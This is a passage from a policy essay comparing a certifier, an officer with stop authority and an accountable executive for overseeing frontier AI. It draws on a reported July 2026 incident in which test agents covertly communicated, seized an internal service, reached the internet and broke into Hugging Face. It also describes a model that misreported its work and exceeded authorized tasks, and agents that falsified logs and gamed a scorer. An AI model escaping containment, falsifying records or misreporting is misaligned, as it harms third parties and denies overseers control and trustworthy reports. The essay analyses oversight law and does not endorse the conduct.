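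If a law covered only public release, the officer could not stop a developer from using a model internally, possibly for months. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, with less and less human oversight. A check at this stage is practical, as OpenAI introduced one for its GPT-6 Astra model. It is an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and it can block internal use. A law could require an AI risk officer to sign the result.

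A certifier needs outside testers' results before signing, but the testers can't produce those results until the certifier lets them use the model. A limited certificate could solve this by naming the testers, the dates and the security conditions.

Certificates for public release could also have conditions. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. Withdrawing a model after release is a blunter measure. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law halts dangerous systems, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the safeguards. Release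 authority matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because other people can keep copies and no officer can withdraw them.

### Testing the powers against the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to reveal the models' full abilities. It ran the models on isolated computers as agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the testing organisation METR with Redwood Research, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

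Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a certifier who checked only public releases would never have seen it. OpenAI did have earlier warnings, which OpenAI described in its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to a cyber evaluation. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
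- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and repaired the weaknesses it knew about.
- On 7 July, the cyber evaluations resumed.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

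Two weeks before the attack, staff considered stopping the tests and decided against it. An officer with a stronger legal power to stop them could have made the same mistake. That power would have helped an officer who knew about the May observation and saw the June alert as part of a pattern. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. At the Palisades nuclear plant, too, warnings did not reach the people who needed them.

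The restart on 7 July was a better opportunity for the officer to intervene. Responders had just found a serious breach, and keeping the tests off would have been easier than interrupting them. The law could require the officer's written approval to resume work after a containment failure, which would give the officer release authority over the restart. The officer might still have approved it, since the agents next used a weakness that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Officers might also give approval without adequate checks, as happened at Kirtland, where officials let repairs begin without confirming that the approved procedures existed.

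A duty to report could have moved information faster. If staff had been obliged to tell the officer about every containment failure immediately, the officer would have learned of the late-May observation about six weeks before the attack. A duty to tell the regulator within 72 hours of the June alert would have given it 11 days' notice. That would have helped only if the regulator had people who could understand the report and ask for the tests to stop. Even with these duties, Hugging Face could not have learned who the attacker was much sooner, because OpenAI itself did not make the connection until 20 July.

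OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to a severe alert. Once an alert reaches its safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

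Another incident shows that stopping a training run can take hours even when the problem is detected quickly. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

Finding everything that needs to stop can take days. OpenAI ended the active cyber tests on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family. On 29 July, it found another version still in use. To carry out an officer's order to halt, the company has to know where every copy is running.

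Perez's broader evidence also suggests that authority is only part of the problem. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. When a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. The exact figures are less certain because language models classified the cases, but the July incident fits the pattern for agents.

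### A release that OpenAI stopped by itself

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although no law required an officer to approve the model. In the company's tests, the model reportedly behaved more deceptively than its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

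Opponents of a mandatory officer can fairly cite this decision, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch of an important product after its own safety tests. But the circumstances were unusual. The company was still dealing with the July incident and had just paused tool use by its most capable models. In August, the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed the company over the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer that faced less public attention and had a competitor about to launch might choose differently.

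The decision also does not show that OpenAI's safety staff can block a launch. Rai and Mint quote Jain on the reasons but do not say who made the final decision. If a statutory certifier had refused approval, the chief executive could not lawfully have released the model the following week without the certifier's signature.

Jain also described a trade-off in the new model's greater persistence on difficult work, which is useful to customers but can keep an agent going when it should stop and ask. Limits set before the tests would have left a certifier less room to bargain over that trade-off. Someone would still have had to decide how much deception to allow, since OpenAI had already released a predecessor that showed some.

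After refusing the release, OpenAI still planned to investigate the model's problems and keep refining it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A certifier who had blocked the release would have had no say over that work. OpenAI had come closer to using stop authority in August, when it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and so paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

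### What could serve as the specification

A Qualified Person compares each batch with limits that a regulator has approved. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the developer's own safety framework, which describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The developer can usually rewrite that framework, as Anthropic did in 2026. A legislature could make the framework more like a marketing authorisation by requiring developers to get a regulator's consent before loosening it.

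The law could instead specify the harm to avoid. Anthropic has presented US lawmakers with a draft bill that would let the government block some releases posing an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* says the threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. An officer cannot measure that risk directly, the way a laboratory measures how fast a tablet dissolves, so somebody would have to devise tests to assess it indirectly.

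Suppose the developer runs a model 1,000 times and it never tries to escape. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of escape attempts is below 0.3 percent. But if customers run the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 attempts a day. The officer would need far more tests, a way to detect attempts after release, or both.

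The tests may also be faulty. ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July incident, asks models to attack software by using a specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Some were probably just hard, but METR found that others were impossible because nobody could use the specified weakness to break in. A model could therefore score lower because the test was faulty.

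The score could also be too high. Agents worked out how to produce the expected answers without completing the tasks, and as METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. A certifier who saw only the final score could not tell whether it reflected hacking skill or cheating.

Results also depend on how the model is run. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that reasoning models do better on many tasks when they have more time to think. A certificate would therefore have to specify the software, instructions and thinking time as well as the weights.

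Factory staff can falsify the batch records that a Qualified Person relies on, but an AI officer would also have to guard against falsification by the model itself. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some entries, all on a small scale. The officer would therefore need logs that the model could not access.

OpenAI's internal tests did find problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, and one flawed cyber evaluation does not show that all AI tests are equally unreliable. For now, though, an officer could more honestly certify that a model had passed agreed tests under stated conditions than that it was safe. A Qualified Person's certificate is also narrow, but the limits a batch must meet draw on trials of the medicine in patients. Much less evidence links a cyber test score to the chance of a disaster.

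### When an updated model counts as a new batch

Copies of a model have identical weights, so certifying each copy would be pointless. The natural equivalent of a batch is a new version. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers update weights almost every week to add features or fix bugs. Weekly certification would mean about 52 signatures a year for each product, which is manageable if the tests take less than a week. Ball also mentions research into models that learn continually, whose weights would keep changing, so there might never be a finished version to certify.

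Giving a model new tools can matter more than changing its weights. Suppose an officer certifies a model that can only answer questions, and the developer later lets it browse the web and run code. A certificate tied to the weights would still be valid, although the model could now act on other people's computers. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an ordinary software installation service that the company had given them for their work.

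A law could define a new batch by what has changed:

| Change | Reasonable requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Substantial further training | Full tests and a new certificate |
| Small fix to the weights | Short tests under a procedure the officer has approved |
| New tools, permissions or internet access | Tests with those tools and a new certificate |
| Much more thinking time | Repeat tests of dangerous capabilities |
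| Weaker safeguards or a new group of users | Fresh risk assessment and a new certificate |
| Related model with different later training | Full tests and its own certificate |

OpenAI's own account supports separate certificates for related models. After an internal model from Astra's family broke into company systems, OpenAI stressed that this model was distinct from Astra because the two had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour. If later training can make Astra safer than that model, it could also make another model in the family more dangerous.

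Approving a procedure for small fixes would save time, but one faulty procedure could let through many bad updates, as the inactivation method at Dugway let through live anthrax. Developers could also split a large change into small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar incentive to keep models just below legal thresholds for computing power. Regulators could reduce the problem by measuring changes from the last fully tested version rather than from last week's.

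### What the older roles rely on

A medicines inspector can enter a factory without an invitation, but METR investigated the July incident at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. Three investigators spent six days on site in total. They received about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR called "often-unreliable".

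METR praised OpenAI's openness and stood by its conclusions. But it acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The Decoder reports that METR thinks thorough investigations would require running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. An inspector checking an AI risk officer's work would need much the same access.

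Parts of an inspectorate exist. The European Commission can fine developers, New York is setting up its own office, and the US Commerce Department employs AI safety researchers. Illinois has passed a law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The new federal Super Intelligence Force is mainly a coordinating body and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

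Finding enough qualified officers may be easier than finding independent ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms build frontier systems, so a few dozen officers and deputies might be enough. Many of the people who understand training at that scale probably work for those firms, own shares in them or might want a job there. The main AI laws set no degree, examination or period of experience that would help a regulator judge candidates. Perez notes that more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a July statement calling for an international ability to pace AI development. Many insiders evidently take the risks seriously, but refusing to approve their own employer's launch would be much harder than signing a statement with colleagues.

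Agreed standards are further away. The White House accord sets no single testing method and leaves the signatories to develop standards together, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Ball and Ramakrishnan say experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous properties and which ones should cause concern. An officer could probably start sooner with containment, because computer security has established practices for isolating machines, limiting access and protecting logs.

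Refusing a release hurts a developer more when its rivals do not face the same check. Every company selling medicines in the EU, including importers, needs a Qualified Person's certificate, but the voluntary accord covers only six companies. In September, three state lawmakers called for a pacing agreement that developers would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. A government could apply a release rule to foreign developers by making certification a condition of selling in its market. It would find it much harder to give an officer power over training in another country.

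### The case for a named officer, and the alternatives

Perez gives a good reason to name someone, which is that a stop button is of little use unless the law also specifies who may press it and what evidence is enough. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or how to decide when work could resume, and the decision to resume was important on 7 July. Perez's own proposed reforms focus on the technical ability to stop, emergency orders to companies that run the infrastructure, and access to evidence for authorities and evaluators. SaferAI found that developers' frameworks often leave the final decision-maker unclear, which is another reason to name someone.

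Many UK financial firms, however, argued that a separate AI executive could let the managers who use AI avoid responsibility, and that an officer without enough power could become a scapegoat. Kierans and colleagues warn that in Japan's nuclear power sector before the Fukushima disaster, formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. An officer who signs complete but uninformative files could make that problem worse.

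Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole, because rules tied to particular models quickly go out of date. Their argument is a stronger objection to a certifier than to an officer like the Radiation Safety Officer, who supervises the whole programme.

Outside auditors depend less on one employer, although developers may pay them. Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. Developers that met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competing certifiers might become lenient to win business, so Ball includes safeguards against this. Certifying the company rather than each model would also avoid arguments about whether each update was a new model.

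Auditors may be too slow for an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents went from reaching the internet to entering Hugging Face's systems in about three days. Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The July incident would also probably have fallen below the bill's threshold for harm.

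The accord calls for each company to have an independent board safety committee that receives reports from internal teams and outside evaluators. The committee could support an officer in a dispute with the chief executive or find out why the same problem keeps returning, but it could not meet every time an alert needed an answer within 30 minutes.

Company liability would cover training, internal use and release without anyone having to define what counts as a new version. Kierans and colleagues explain that US courts can judge a company by what was reasonable, even if its whole industry did less. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. Voluntary AI standards could gain legal force in the same way, and good safety records could help a careful developer defend itself.

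But courts award damages after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay. US law already limits liability for nuclear accidents to the insurance available to the industry. Senators have discussed legally requiring developers to take reasonable precautions and letting the commerce secretary demand proof and send government auditors. A Reuters report published by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to become law.

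Other proposals give the veto to the government. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would require federal approval before any advanced model's public release, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. As published or reported, none of these proposals develops the role of a statutory officer inside the company who can veto a release. Medicines law remains the closest precedent for that role.

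### A certifier, an officer who can stop work, or an accountable executive

| Problem | Certifier | Officer with stop authority | Accountable executive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research model escapes during a test | Misses it, unless tests also need a certificate | Can catch it if warned in time | May have paid for better containment; otherwise answers afterwards |
| Model fails safety tests before launch | Blocks it by not signing | Must learn of the result and intervene | Can launch and defend the decision later |
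| Released model gains powerful tools | Catches it if the law requires a new certificate | Catches it if somebody mentions the change | May overlook it among many product decisions |
| Model passes every test, then behaves dangerously | Misses it | Can limit harm after the first signs, unless the weights are public | Answers if the tests were unreasonably weak |
| Safety team is short of staff for a year | Sees poor files and delays | Sees alerts that nobody investigates | Can fix the budget and is responsible if they do not |

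A certifier is best at catching problems that tests can reveal in advance. Frequent updates would make certification somewhat routine, but much of the company's revenue could still depend on one officer's signature at a major launch. Extending certification to internal use and risky tests would cover more of the danger. For those tests, the officer could certify the containment rather than the model, since the purpose of the tests is to find out what the model can do.

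An officer with stop authority could act at every stage but would need deputies with full authority at night and on weekends. False alarms would also cause constant conflict. Suppose monitors raise 20 alerts a week about one training run, and each causes a two-hour pause. The run would lose 40 hours, almost a quarter of the week, and its managers would soon press the officer to ignore the less alarming signals. Better monitoring and quick restarts would make it easier for the officer to stop the work when in doubt.

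An accountable executive controls budgets and can change how teams work. The law also would not have to define what counts as a new batch. But the executive also has a business to run, and the regulator acts mainly after something has gone wrong. Under a rule like the UK's Duty of Responsibility, an executive could say that on 27 June the monitoring worked and trained staff made a reasonable judgement. The regulator's better argument would be that the company had no reliable way to get the May warning to its leaders. The regulator would first have to show that the company broke a rule, so the law would need to require developers to contain the models they test.
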